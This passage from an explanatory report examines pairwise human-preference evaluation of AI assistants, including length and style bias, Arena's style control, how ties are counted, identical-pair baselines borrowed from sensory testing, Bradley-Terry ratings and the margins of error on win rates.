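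Yang and colleagues do not treat the whole 66 per cent as bias. Covering exceptions and awkward details, as good legal work often does, takes space, and a weaker output that the model rewrites at nearly twice the length may contain more useful analysis than the original. The experiment shows that lawyers' choices can reverse when the other document becomes the longer one, but it does not establish how many of those reversals were mistakes.

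### Adjusting the votes after the fact

Most comparison sites can't commission new answers at chosen lengths, so they adjust statistically. The adjustment works on log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B. An even split has log-odds of 0, and a 60–40 split has log-odds of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The model is

log-odds of a vote for A = (β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub>) + αs + γd

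where β<sub>A</sub> and β<sub>B</sub> are the assistants' strengths in the Bradley-Terry model, s is +1 when A appears first and −1 when it appears second, and d is the difference in length or formatting. The computer finds the values of β, α and γ that best fit all the votes. The term for order is an old addition, which *DIAL* (2026) traces to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977.

In the earlier example, A won 60 per cent of votes when first and 50 per cent when second, so its log-odds were 0.41 and 0. The model splits these into a strength difference of about 0.20 and a position effect of about 0.20. The position effect raises A's log-odds when A is first and lowers them when it is second. A strength difference of 0.20 corresponds to a win rate of 55 per cent, the same as balancing gave.

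Suppose A also writes 200 more words than B, and across all the votes each extra 100 words raises the log-odds of winning by 0.1. Length then accounts for A's entire lead of 0.20, and the adjusted result is a draw.

The method works only if position and length vary enough to separate their effects from that of quality. If A always appeared first, no calculation could distinguish its strength from the advantage of going first. The same problem arises with length when the better answer is nearly always the longer one. This is why the lawyers' original votes could not separate the effect of quality from that of length, and the researchers had to reverse the lengths. A large public site provides more variation, because each model faces many opponents and writes at different lengths for different prompts.

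### What happened to the rankings

Chatbot Arena introduced an adjustment of this kind, called style control, in August 2024. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group then running the site, explains that the method adjusts for the length of each answer and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two answers by their total. Twenty extra tokens (words or parts of words) therefore count far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The published formula has no term for position, so it relies on each assistant appearing about equally often in each position.

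Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. These figures partly reflect correlations between the features. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

Some models moved a long way in the overall ranking:

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
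|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Several models shared sixth place before the adjustment, so a modest change in score could shift one of them by several ranks. Still, Grok-2 mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had looked equally good, and the adjustment put 14 places between them. The site later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

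Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports similar patterns among different users, who compared answers during their ordinary conversations on the company's chat service. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20 per cent of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. After adjustment for length, formatting and loading time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat moved from second to first.

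People tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may take a delay as a sign of careful thought. But some slow models had spent longer reasoning, which Scale AI found helped on harder prompts. Adjusting the votes for delay could therefore remove a real difference in quality along with the bias.

### When the adjustment goes too far

The same thing can happen with length. The regression doesn't account for what the answers say, so if raters prefer longer answers because they include a step or a necessary warning that shorter ones omit, the length coefficient captures part of the value of that content. Adjusting for length then removes that credit from the assistant that supplied it. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. It calls its analysis observational for this reason, and Arena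 repeats the caution for the later work on tone.

A single length coefficient also averages over very different requests. Extra words might improve a tutorial but irritate someone who wanted a postcode. An average adjustment would then penalize the tutorial too much and some of the padding elsewhere too little.

A length adjustment meant to discount padding can over-correct and penalise honest answers, which often need room for conditions and exceptions. In the ibuprofen example, the short, false answer won 80 per cent of the votes. If the regression estimates that being shorter lowered its log-odds of winning by 0.25, the adjustment raises its win rate to about 84 per cent.

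### Is style a nuisance?

Scale AI says style should be separated from a model's "core capabilities". LMSYS illustrates why with two hypothetical models, one accurate but terse and the other weaker on substance but long, flowery and well formatted. If the second ranks higher, readers who treat the ranking as a guide to correctness will wrongly conclude that it is the more accurate model.

But Arena has since argued that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because communicating well is part of an assistant's job. It worries more that an attractive answer may hide errors, and it prefers to check the facts directly instead of treating style as a warning sign.

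Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. Formatting should count if the claim is that people like using an assistant, but it distorts the comparison if the claim is that the assistant knows more law. A claim about alignment falls between these, since it depends on what users would want if fully informed. They would probably want a heading that makes a safety warning easy to find, and would have less use for three paragraphs of restatement that only make the answer look thorough.

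The adjusted and unadjusted rankings are therefore most useful side by side. If a model still leads after the adjustment, the measured features don't fully explain its lead. When a lead disappears, readers can't tell from the votes whether it came from padding or from useful detail.

### Rewriting the same answer

An experiment could easily isolate the effect of formatting. If raters see the same words with and without headings, bold text and lists, in both orders, any consistent preference must be due to the formatting. There is already tentative evidence of this effect. Scale AI noticed that OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text, and adjusting for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth place.

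The effect of length is harder to isolate, because adding words usually adds content. A researcher would start with a short answer and list every claim, condition and piece of advice in it. A writer would then produce two versions twice as long, one that makes only the same points and one that adds useful material. People who aren't voting would check both versions against the list. Raters would then compare the three answers in pairs, without knowing how they were made.

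| Pair | What differs | What the vote measures |
|---|---|---|
| Short and padded | Length | The effect of extra words alone |
| Short and fuller | Length and content | The combined effect |
| Padded and fuller | Content | The value of the new material |

Suppose the padded version beats the short one 58 per cent of the time and the fuller version beats it 70 per cent of the time. Extra words alone would then account for about two-fifths of the fuller version's lead over the short one. If the regression model describes these raters well, the fuller version should also beat the padded one about 63 per cent of the time. A very different result would mean that the effects of length and content aren't additive.

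LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. The lawyers' study came close to this design, but its longer documents could also contain new analysis. Keeping the content constant is difficult because padding can bury a point and cutting can remove an important hedge. Many raters may also have no preference between a short answer and a padded one, so the ballot must let them record a tie.

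## What does a tie mean, and how should it be counted?

Raters may choose a tie for at least four reasons. Some see no difference between the answers. Others see a difference but don't care about it, as when two recipes give the same steps in a different order. Some think both answers are bad. Others can't judge, as when two answers about ibuprofen conflict and the rater doesn't know which is right.

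The reason for a tie matters if the votes are used as evidence about alignment. If raters choose a tie because they see no difference between the answers, the two assistants may well behave alike on those prompts. But raters may also choose a tie because they can't judge the answers, in which case one assistant may be giving sound advice and the other dangerous advice.

Arena separated one of these reasons from the others when it added its "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023. The rise in "both are bad" votes that Chen and colleagues found came from a fall in votes for a winner, while the share of ties (18.7 per cent overall) did not change. Counting both kinds of vote as ties would make it look as if the models were becoming more alike, even though voters had only become harder to please.

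A vote that both answers are bad also loses information, because it doesn't record which was worse. A voter could fairly reject both an answer with a clumsy error and one that could put someone in hospital. The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human comparisons, limit this loss by allowing annotators to reject both responses only for egregious failures and requiring them to explain every choice in a sentence or two.

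### One set of votes, three win rates

Suppose A wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with B, ties 30 per cent and loses 30 per cent. A's win rate is 40 per cent if only wins count, 55 per cent if a tie counts as half a win, and 57 per cent if ties are left out. The choice of rule can also change which of two assistants looks better. Suppose a third assistant, C, faces the same opponent and raters rarely call a tie:

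| Counting rule | A (40 wins, 30 ties, 30 losses) | C (54 wins, 4 ties, 42 losses) |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 40% | 54% |
| Ties as half a win | 55% | 56% |
| Ties dropped | 57% | 56% |

C is ahead when ties count as half a win, and A is ahead when ties are left out. Both rules are common. Petrova and colleagues give half a point for a tie in their main score, while many analyses of Arena's votes use only the decided ones.

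If the variance is calculated correctly, though, halving ties and dropping them give equally strong evidence that A beats B. Quirk's, a market-research magazine, gives the variance for a test with three outcomes. If A and B are equally popular, the variance of the gap between their shares is roughly the proportion of decided votes divided by the total number of votes. If A gets 400 of 1,000 votes, B gets 300 and the other 300 are ties, A leads by 100 votes with a standard error of about 26, which puts it 3.8 standard errors ahead. Dropping the ties and testing 400 against 300 gives the same 3.8.

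Analysts often miscalculate the strength of the evidence when some votes are ties. With 400 wins, 300 losses and 300 ties, an analyst who counts each tie as half a win and then treats the result as 550 wins in 1,000 ordinary votes gets a lead of 3.2 standard errors. This is too low, because a half vote varies less than a win or a loss. Some researchers instead divide the ties in proportion to the decided votes, which turns 400–300 into 571–429. This gives 4.5 standard errors, which is too high because it counts 300 ties as preferences.

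How ties are counted affects estimates of how many votes a study needs. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) calculated leads for pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decided votes. At the tenth percentile, where pairs are close, the lead over an even split was 13.3 percentage points with ties dropped and 10.5 with ties counted as half a vote for each model. Lee estimates that detecting these leads takes 186 and 300 votes, respectively. But the 186 excludes ties, and the formula behind the 300 treats half votes as if they varied as much as whole ones. After correcting for these differences, both methods need roughly 235 comparisons in total if about a fifth of votes are ties.

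### Preferences between identical samples

People with no preference don't always choose the tie option. When given the same thing twice, many still report a preference. In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003) studied more than 2,000 consumers in several cultures. They proposed using people's answers about identical samples as the baseline for a preference test, instead of the usual assumption about how people with no preference respond.

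Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, gave people pairs of potato chips, orange juices and chocolate chip cookies. Some were "placebo" pairs, which contained the same product twice. A majority of people stated a preference between the identical samples even when they could answer "no preference". There were slightly fewer false preferences when people rated how much they liked each sample on a nine-point scale, and the fewest when they used a six-point scale that mixed liking with willingness to buy. Kim and colleagues attribute that last result to the six-point scale having fewer categories, which makes it easier to give two samples the same score by accident.

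Most people also leave a tie option unused when the difference is small. *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (Lam, King and colleagues, 2015) compared fruit drinks with 7 and 8 per cent sugar, and regular and lightly salted potato chips. Each of its three kinds of test included identical samples as well as different ones. Fewer than 30 per cent of people chose "no preference" in any of the tests. The group leaned towards the sweeter drink and the saltier chips, but individuals were inconsistent. Lam and colleagues note on their poster, which reports 90 participants, that even people who answered consistently within one kind of test often changed their answer in another.

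One explanation is that the question itself implies a difference. Taste testers who receive two cups with different codes may reasonably assume the contents differ. Sensory researchers call such cues hidden demand characteristics. A website that asks visitors which of two chatbots is better gives them similar cues.

Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, say that researchers can use responses to identical pairs as a baseline, or can remove everyone who states a preference between identical samples. According to Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues (2014), in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, removing these people usually leaves only 20 to 35 per cent of the original participants. When Xia and colleagues used unusual instructions and questions to reverse the hidden cues, 80 to 90 per cent remained.

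Such a large change from rewording suggests that false preferences come more from the test than from a fixed group of careless people. It also makes screening less attractive, since a researcher could discard two-thirds of a panel for responding normally to a leading question. However, rewording that encourages people to report no preference might also suppress weak but real preferences.

### The identical pair as a baseline

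Two answers from the same assistant to the same prompt usually differ in wording, and one may be better by luck. Raters can therefore have a real preference between them, which is much less likely with two cups poured from one carton. Such a pair can still serve as a control, as it does for position bias. Showing the same text twice would be a stricter control, but raters would probably notice.

Product testers call the share of people who state a preference between identical samples the identicality norm. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, examined ways of comparing the three-way split for a real pair with the split for an identical pair. Suppose 600 people each cast one vote, half of them on answers from assistants A and B and half on two answers from A:

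| Pair | First source | No preference | Second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 138 | 30 | 132 |
| A against A | 120 | 60 | 120 |

A and B look about equally good by win rate alone, since A has 51 per cent of the decided votes. But raters were half as likely to call a tie between A and B as between two answers from A. If both pairs had the same underlying split, each row should be close to their average of 129, 45 and 126. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences from these expected counts, each divided by the expected count. It is 11.8, well above the 5.99 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level, and most of it comes from the difference in ties.

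People probably notice a difference between A and B but disagree about which they prefer. One group might like A's brevity and another B's detail. Christensen and colleagues note that identicality norms can reveal such divided preferences even when each person votes only once. If the A–B split had been close to 120–60–120, the votes would not have been evidence that raters found the two assistants any more different than two answers from the same assistant.

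The baseline has a margin of error too. Christensen and colleagues found that an earlier test, which treated the baseline as exactly known, produced too many false positives unless the baseline came from a very large sample. In the example, treating the 40–20–40 split as exact would raise the statistic from 11.8 to 18.9. With 300 votes on each pair and no real difference, it would produce a false positive about 22 per cent of the time instead of 5. With 3,000 votes on the identical pair, the rate would fall to about 7 per cent. Christensen and colleagues compared five chi-square tests, and two performed well at the sample sizes researchers typically use.

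*A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test* (Bi, Lee and O'Mahony, 2015) uses an identical pair and a pair of different products to estimate two quantities separately: how different people perceive the products to be (d′), and how big a difference has to feel before they state a preference (τ). For the identical pair, d′ should be zero, so the tie rate depends only on τ. A 20 per cent tie rate for that pair implies a τ of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which means people state a preference even when the difference they perceive is quite slight. Without the identical pair, a low tie rate could mean either that the assistants are very different or that raters rarely admit to having no preference.

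### Can raters tell the assistants apart?

A preference test isn't designed to show whether people perceive a difference. ASTM's *E2263*, an industry standard for preference tests, refers readers elsewhere for that. Quirk's similarly notes that near-even results can come from divided tastes or from people who can't tell the products apart.

The triangle test checks whether people can tell two products apart. Each person receives three samples, two of them alike, and has to pick the odd one out. FAO's *Practical example of the application of the simple triangular test* describes a manufacturer who has changed a recipe and wants to know whether anyone can taste the change. Twelve assessors each receive one set, and the six possible orders (ABB, AAB, ABA, BAA, BBA and BAB) appear twice each. A guess is right a third of the time, so guessing alone would produce about four correct answers. Eight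 are enough to conclude at the 5 per cent level that the recipes taste different, because the chance of getting eight or more right by guessing is less than 2 per cent.

With chatbots, a rater would see three answers to one prompt, two from one assistant and one from the other, and try to pick the odd one out. All three would be worded differently, so the rater would have to spot something that two of them share. If a proportion d of raters can do this and the rest guess, the proportion who choose correctly is c = d + (1 − d)/3, so d = (3c − 1)/2. If half the raters choose correctly, about a quarter can tell the assistants apart on that prompt.

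The result of a triangle test depends heavily on the prompts. Raters probably couldn't tell two assistants apart by their answers to a question about the capital of Australia, but a question about drug interactions might reveal a difference. A correct choice also doesn't mean the difference is important, since raters could recognize an assistant by its bullet points. Picking the odd one out is harder than saying which answer is nicer, so a small difference may show up in a large number of preference votes before it shows up in a triangle test.

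Researchers have long combined preference tests with tests of whether people can tell products apart. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) compared a format with four paired comparisons to one with two triangle tests and a single paired comparison, because people who can't tell the products apart choose at random and distort the preference result. Many sensory researchers now favour the tetrad test, in which people sort four samples into two matching pairs. Ennis and Christensen, in *A Thurstonian comparison of the Tetrad and Degree of Difference tests*, report that it has outperformed the triangle test in theory and practice.

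Testing both abilities can also show what a tie means. In two of the three tests in Lam and colleagues' study, people who said they had no preference then answered a discrimination question. Some couldn't tell the samples apart, while others could but didn't mind the difference.

### Two models of a tie

The basic Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties. Statisticians usually add them in one of two ways. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes both and applies them to Arena's votes. Both start from a number π = e<sup>β</sup> for each assistant, where β is its Bradley-Terry strength.

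Rao and Kupper's model (1967) assumes that a rater calls a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than a threshold η. With ν = e<sup>η</sup>,

P(A wins) = π<sub>A</sub>/(π<sub>A</sub> + νπ<sub>B</sub>)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)π<sub>A</sub>π<sub>B</sub>/[(π<sub>A</sub> + νπ<sub>B</sub>)(νπ<sub>A</sub> + π<sub>B</sub>)]

If the threshold is zero, ν is 1, ties disappear and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model remains.

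Davidson's model (1970) treats a tie as a third option with its own tendency to attract votes. Here ν is a separate parameter that measures that tendency:

P(A wins) = π<sub>A</sub>/(π<sub>A</sub> + π<sub>B</sub> + ν√(π<sub>A</sub>π<sub>B</sub>))

P(tie) = ν√(π<sub>A</sub>π<sub>B</sub>)/(π<sub>A</sub> + π<sub>B</sub> + ν√(π<sub>A</sub>π<sub>B</sub>))

Under Luce's choice axiom, the odds between two options stay the same regardless of what other options are available, so removing the tie button should leave the odds of A against B unchanged.

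The models differ on how voters who call a tie would choose if they had to. For the 40–30–30 split, Davidson's model gives a strength ratio of 4 to 3, so A would win 57 per cent of votes if everyone had to choose, the same figure as dropping the ties. This implies that voters who called a tie lean towards A as strongly as everyone else. Rao and Kupper's model gives a ratio of about 1.25 and a forced-choice win rate of 55.5 per cent, close to the figure with ties counted as half, which implies that those voters are nearly evenly divided.

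Neither model distinguishes a rater who sees no difference from one who can't judge. Both also assume that ties become more common as the assistants get closer in strength, and the evidence for that is mixed. In Lee's data, the median tie rate was 11.4 per cent across well-sampled pairs and 21.1 per cent among those within ten points of an even split, but only six pairs were that close. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 per cent of Arena votes between versions of one model were ties, compared with 35 per cent between unrelated models.

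Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found instead that the gap between two models' ratings had almost no relationship to the chance of a tie in 106,000 Arena comparisons. The prompt mattered more. They had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, and found ties about 37 per cent more likely on the easiest prompts and 35 per cent more likely on the most objective ones. If both assistants correctly name the capital of Australia, for example, a tie mostly reflects how easy the question was.

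This is a reason not to count ties as half, because counting them that way pulls two models' ratings together whenever visitors ask easy questions. Tang and colleagues tested this by ignoring ties when they updated the ratings. Across four rating systems, predictions of later results, which still included ties, improved by 0.5 to 3 per cent in relative terms. Ignoring the same number of votes at random did not help. The gain is small, though, and ties made up 30 to 40 per cent of the data, which suggests that they included votes rejecting both answers. People presumably reject both answers more often on hard prompts, so mixing in those votes could hide some of the relationship between ties and how closely matched the models are.

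Some AI models also tie more often than others. Ameli and colleagues found that the original versions of both statistical models, which use one tie parameter for all pairs, fitted ties with errors of more than 10 per cent. Giving each AI model its own tendency to tie cut the errors by a factor of about 100. The order of the leading AI models hardly changed, so this refinement matters more for studying ties than for finding out which models rank highest.

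How ties are counted can affect research findings as well as rankings. Bakshi and colleagues report that votes between versions of one model are more one-sided than the models' overall scores predict. The log-odds are 1.37 times the predicted size when ties are dropped, but 1.19 times when a tie counts as half a win for each version.

### Should raters have to choose?

Under ASTM's forced-choice procedure, people must pick a sample even if they pick at random. This makes the results simpler to analyse and removes differences in how readily people declare a tie. It can also draw out weak preferences from people who would otherwise have chosen a tie to avoid deciding.

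Forcing people who tied to choose could strengthen or weaken the evidence, depending on how they would vote. In the example with 1,000 votes and 300 ties, A was 3.8 standard errors ahead. If the people who tied split as Davidson's model implies, A's lead would grow to about 4.5 standard errors. If they split as Rao and Kupper's model implies, it would shrink to about 3.5, because their nearly random choices would add more noise than information.

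A forced choice also hides the difference between an even split of opinion and general indifference. That difference matters to a developer who wants to replace an old model with a cheaper one. If users can't tell the two apart, they won't mind the change, but if half of them strongly prefer the old model, that half will. The problem is worse for claims about alignment, because a forced vote counts "I can't tell which of these is true" as support for one of the answers.

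Offering a tie removes some random votes, but the identical samples show that it doesn't remove all of them. A ballot could get the benefits of both allowing ties and forcing a choice by asking people who choose a tie which answer they would pick if they had to. It could also ask why they chose a tie. The extra questions take more time, which is a reason to ask them of paid raters instead of visitors who came to a website for help with something else.

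### Two-thirds of raters tied on safety

The tie rate can vary widely with the question, even when the raters and conversations are the same. In Petrova and colleagues' HUMAINE study, 10 per cent of verdicts on the overall winner were ties. The figure was between 17 and 20 per cent for communication style and between 32 and 39 per cent for task performance, depending on the age group. For trust, ethics and safety, it was 65 per cent.

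If people named an overall winner in 90 per cent of comparisons and called a tie on safety in 65 per cent, at least 55 per cent must have had an overall winner but no winner on safety. So in most of the study's comparisons, people saw no safety difference between the two assistants and chose the better one for other reasons.

When ties are this common, the win rate also depends heavily on how they are counted. If an assistant won 20 per cent of safety comparisons, tied 65 per cent and lost 15 per cent, its win rate would be 52.5 per cent with ties counted as half and 57 per cent with ties dropped. The second figure is based on only 35 per cent of the comparisons.

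Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similarly safe, or that safety is hard to judge in this kind of conversation. They lean towards the second explanation. Requests for information made up 71.5 per cent of the conversations, and common subjects included sport, technology and cooking. An assistant has few chances to behave dangerously when discussing football. It has more when discussing health, the most common subject at 12.9 per cent, but a rater might not recognise unsafe advice.

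The question may also have been unclear, because it asked about reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety together. A rater who found A more open about its uncertainty and B more careful about risks could reasonably have called that a tie. The form offered only A, B or a tie, so raters could not record that they had seen no relevant evidence.

Researchers could test each of these explanations. If the models are alike, direct tests of their behaviour should show little difference. If the conversations gave raters no basis for choosing, ties should become less common with prompts that require a choice between safe and unsafe conduct, such as requests for advice in a medical emergency. Petrova and colleagues recommend such specialised scenarios. If the wording of the question was the problem, asking about each quality separately should reduce ties even on the original conversations.

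Identical pairs, in which both answers come from the same assistant, would help here too. If 65 per cent of raters also tied on safety for those pairs, the study's result would be little evidence that raters saw safety differences between models. If 85 per cent did, raters must have noticed something in the other pairs. Replacing the single tie button with "equally safe" and "I can't tell" would add detail, particularly if researchers reported the two by topic. If raters often chose "I can't tell" on medical questions, that would suggest they lacked the knowledge to judge, while on football questions it would suggest there was nothing to judge.

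## What does a win-rate percentage estimate, and how precisely?

If assistant A wins 220 of 400 decided comparisons with assistant B, its win rate is 55 per cent. This figure estimates the probability that a random rater from the study's rater pool prefers A's answer to B's on a random prompt from its prompt pool. Different raters, prompts or opponents can change that probability even if A stays the same.

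### The same assistant, different win rates

A model's win rate depends on its opponents, and can depend even more on the prompts. In early Arena data, GPT-4 Turbo did much better against weak opponents than strong ones. To compare topics, Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several and had an AI judge compare answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 96.7 per cent of the time on Python game programming but 53.3 per cent on film recommendations. If nine in ten prompts were about films and the rest about programming, GPT-4 would win about 58 per cent of the time overall. With the proportions reversed, it would win about 92 per cent.

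To see how much the choice of raters matters, the same team had two graduate students judge 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo that Arena visitors had already judged. The students checked the answers with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. The visitors had preferred GPT-4 Turbo 76.3 per cent of the time, while one student preferred it 82.5 per cent of the time and the other 89.4 per cent. The students differed from the visitors in both background and effort, so the result doesn't show which difference raised the figure.

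Groups of visitors can also disagree about which model is better. In *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) split Arena's votes by the language of the prompt and calculated how often two language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, would favour opposite models. For the five most disputed pairs, this happened 42 to 47 per cent of the time. For example, several non-English groups preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4 Thinking, although Claude was stronger overall. Disagreement on a typical pair is lower, because these five pairs are the most extreme and a language group with few votes will sometimes reverse a result by chance.

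In food research, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (E2263, 2012 edition) describes preference as a subjective response rather than an intrinsic attribute of the product, and warns that results always depend on the population sampled.

### From votes to strengths

Assistants can't be ranked directly by their win rates against different opponents, because winning 60 per cent of comparisons against a strong assistant may be more impressive than winning 80 per cent against a weak one. Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model address this by giving each assistant a strength, written here as a for A and b for B.

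Thurstone assumed that the difference between a rater's two reactions follows a normal distribution centred on a − b, which gives the formula with Φ. If it follows a logistic distribution instead, which has a similar shape but slightly heavier tails, the result is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(a − b)</sup>)

Solving for the gap in strength gives a − b = ln(P/(1 − P)), the log-odds of a win. For 220 wins and 180 losses, the gap is ln(220/180), or about 0.20.

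The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models can both predict the result between two assistants that have not been compared directly. Suppose A beats B 80 per cent of the time and B beats C 80 per cent of the time. Bradley-Terry multiplies the two odds of 4 to 1 to get 16 to 1, so it predicts that A beats C 94.1 per cent of the time. Thurstone's model adds two gaps of 0.84σ and predicts 95.4 per cent. The choice of model therefore matters little here, and much less than the assumption both models share, that one number per assistant is enough.

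With many assistants, a computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. At that solution, each assistant's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Upsets therefore have a large effect. If A's estimated chance of beating a weak opponent is 95 per cent, a win puts A only 0.05 above expectation but a loss puts it 0.95 below, so one loss to that opponent cancels out 19 wins against it.

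Arena originally used Elo ratings, which chess federations use to follow players whose skill changes. Clayton, a researcher who blogs about rating systems, explains that Bradley-Terry suits AI models better because a model's ability should stay roughly constant. It may still change if a company alters the model's instructions or settings without changing its name, and the Bradley-Terry fit then averages the old and new versions.

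### What the points mean

Arena publishes model strengths on a chess-style scale. If one model beats another with probability P, the gap between them is 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(P/(1 − P)) points, which is about 174 times the natural log-odds of a win.

| Win rate | Log-odds | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 7 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 35 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 147 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 241 |
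| 90% | 2.20 | 382 |

A 10-point lead on a leaderboard means winning about 51.4 per cent of comparisons, though it can look decisive. For planning taste tests, ASTM classes splits below 55 per cent as small, and by that standard any lead under 35 points would be small. The conversion from points to win rate also depends on how ties are counted. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Arena's method in which each tie counts as half a win for both models.

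Only the differences between models' Arena scores are meaningful. Huang and colleagues note that Arena fixed the scale by assigning 1,114 points to Mixtral 8x7B. Adding 500 points to every model's score would leave all the predicted win rates unchanged, so no score can serve as a pass mark for quality or safety.

### Frequency of preference is not size of preference

Suppose two assistants, A and B, give identical answers except that B misspells one word in each. If every rater notices, A wins 100 per cent of the time and its lead in rating points is infinite, even though nobody would be much worse off with B.

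ASTM states that a paired preference test "does not directly determine the magnitude of preference". In Thurstone's formula, the win rate depends on the difference between the average reactions to the two assistants, divided by σ, the variability of that difference, so a small difference produces a high win rate if σ is smaller still. An assistant can also lose despite greatly benefiting a minority of users. For example, if A saves 40 per cent of users an hour of work and the other 60 per cent find its phrasing slightly clumsy, A loses by 60 to 40.

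How much better one answer is than the other matters particularly for alignment, because the worst failures may be rare. Suppose assistant A's answers are slightly more pleasant than B's on 98 of 100 prompts, but on the other two A recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. Even if every rater spots the danger, A wins 98 per cent of the comparisons and leads by 676 Elo points. Correcting both answers could raise its win rate by at most two percentage points.

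A graded response scale helps with this. Asking raters how confident they are, as Huang and colleagues recommend, might also help, because a ranking could then give more weight to confident votes. Neither method shows how large a harm is if raters don't recognise it.

### The margin of error on 400 votes

If the 400 votes in the opening example are independent, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.55 × 0.45/400), or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 55 per cent, from 50.1 to 59.9 per cent. If researchers repeated the study many times with new raters and prompts from the same pools, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true win rate for those pools.

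In points, the interval runs from about 1 to 70, so the data are compatible with both near equality and a lead twice as large as the one observed.

The calculation changes if the votes come from only 40 people who cast ten each. Someone who likes short answers may favour the same assistant repeatedly, so their tenth vote adds less information than a first vote from somebody new. This is clustering. If any two votes by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, and each rater casts m votes, the variance of the win rate is larger by a factor of

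1 + (m − 1)ρ

because each vote is correlated with m − 1 others. With ten votes each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The standard error rises to 3.4 points, and the interval widens to between 48.3 and 61.7 per cent. The 400 votes carry about as much information as 211 independent ones, and they no longer establish that A is ahead.

Asking the same people for more votes improves precision less and less. At 100 votes each, the 40 raters would give 4,000 votes, which would be about as precise as 367 independent ones. However many votes they gave, the precision could never exceed that of 400 independent votes, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having sampled only 40 people's tastes.

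ASTM's standard does not cover tests in which the same person judges more than once. For those tests, statisticians can use a beta-binomial model, which gives each rater a probability of choosing A, drawn from a beta distribution over the range 0 to 1. The model treats the rater's votes as independent tosses of a coin weighted by that probability. If the beta distribution has parameters α and β, the average probability is α/(α + β) and the correlation between any two votes by the same rater is 1/(α + β + 1).

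An average of 55 per cent and a correlation of 0.1 require α = 4.95 and β = 4.05. Raters' probabilities of choosing A then have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so some raters lean clearly towards B while others choose A most of the time. If all 40 raters had the same 55 per cent probability, about one of them would choose A nine or ten times out of ten, compared with three or four under the beta-binomial model. A researcher can therefore look for clustering by checking whether more raters vote almost entirely one way than a shared probability would produce.

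### Prompts form clusters too

Raters who see the same prompt often judge the same two answers, so their votes are also correlated. Suppose the 400 votes cover 20 prompts, with 20 raters on each, and votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. This correlation alone multiplies the variance by 4.8. If the same votes also come from 40 people casting ten each, with a correlation of 0.1, and nobody judges a prompt twice, the two correlations together multiply the variance by 5.7. The interval then runs from 43 to 67 per cent.

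This wider interval is the right one for a claim about new prompts of the same kind, and claims about alignment nearly always concern untested prompts. If the 20 prompts were the only ones of interest, variation between prompts would not be a source of error, and the interval would only need to account for variation between raters.

Researchers can account for clustered votes with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. They need to draw whole raters or whole prompts, with all their votes, because drawing individual votes treats them as independent. Huang and colleagues point out that the bootstrap intervals on Arena's leaderboard depended on the assumption that votes are independent, even though the same person may vote on several prompts.

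It is hard to say how much this matters on Arena. Chiang and colleagues had collected 243,329 votes from 90,051 people, an average of 2.7 each. If everyone cast about that many, a correlation of 0.1 between one person's votes would increase the variance by only 17 per cent. But if nine people in ten cast one vote and the tenth cast 18, the average would still be 2.7 and the variance would more than double. Each person's votes also mostly involve different models, which weakens the correlation unless the person has a general preference, such as one for long answers, that affects many pairs.

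### What a single ranking hides

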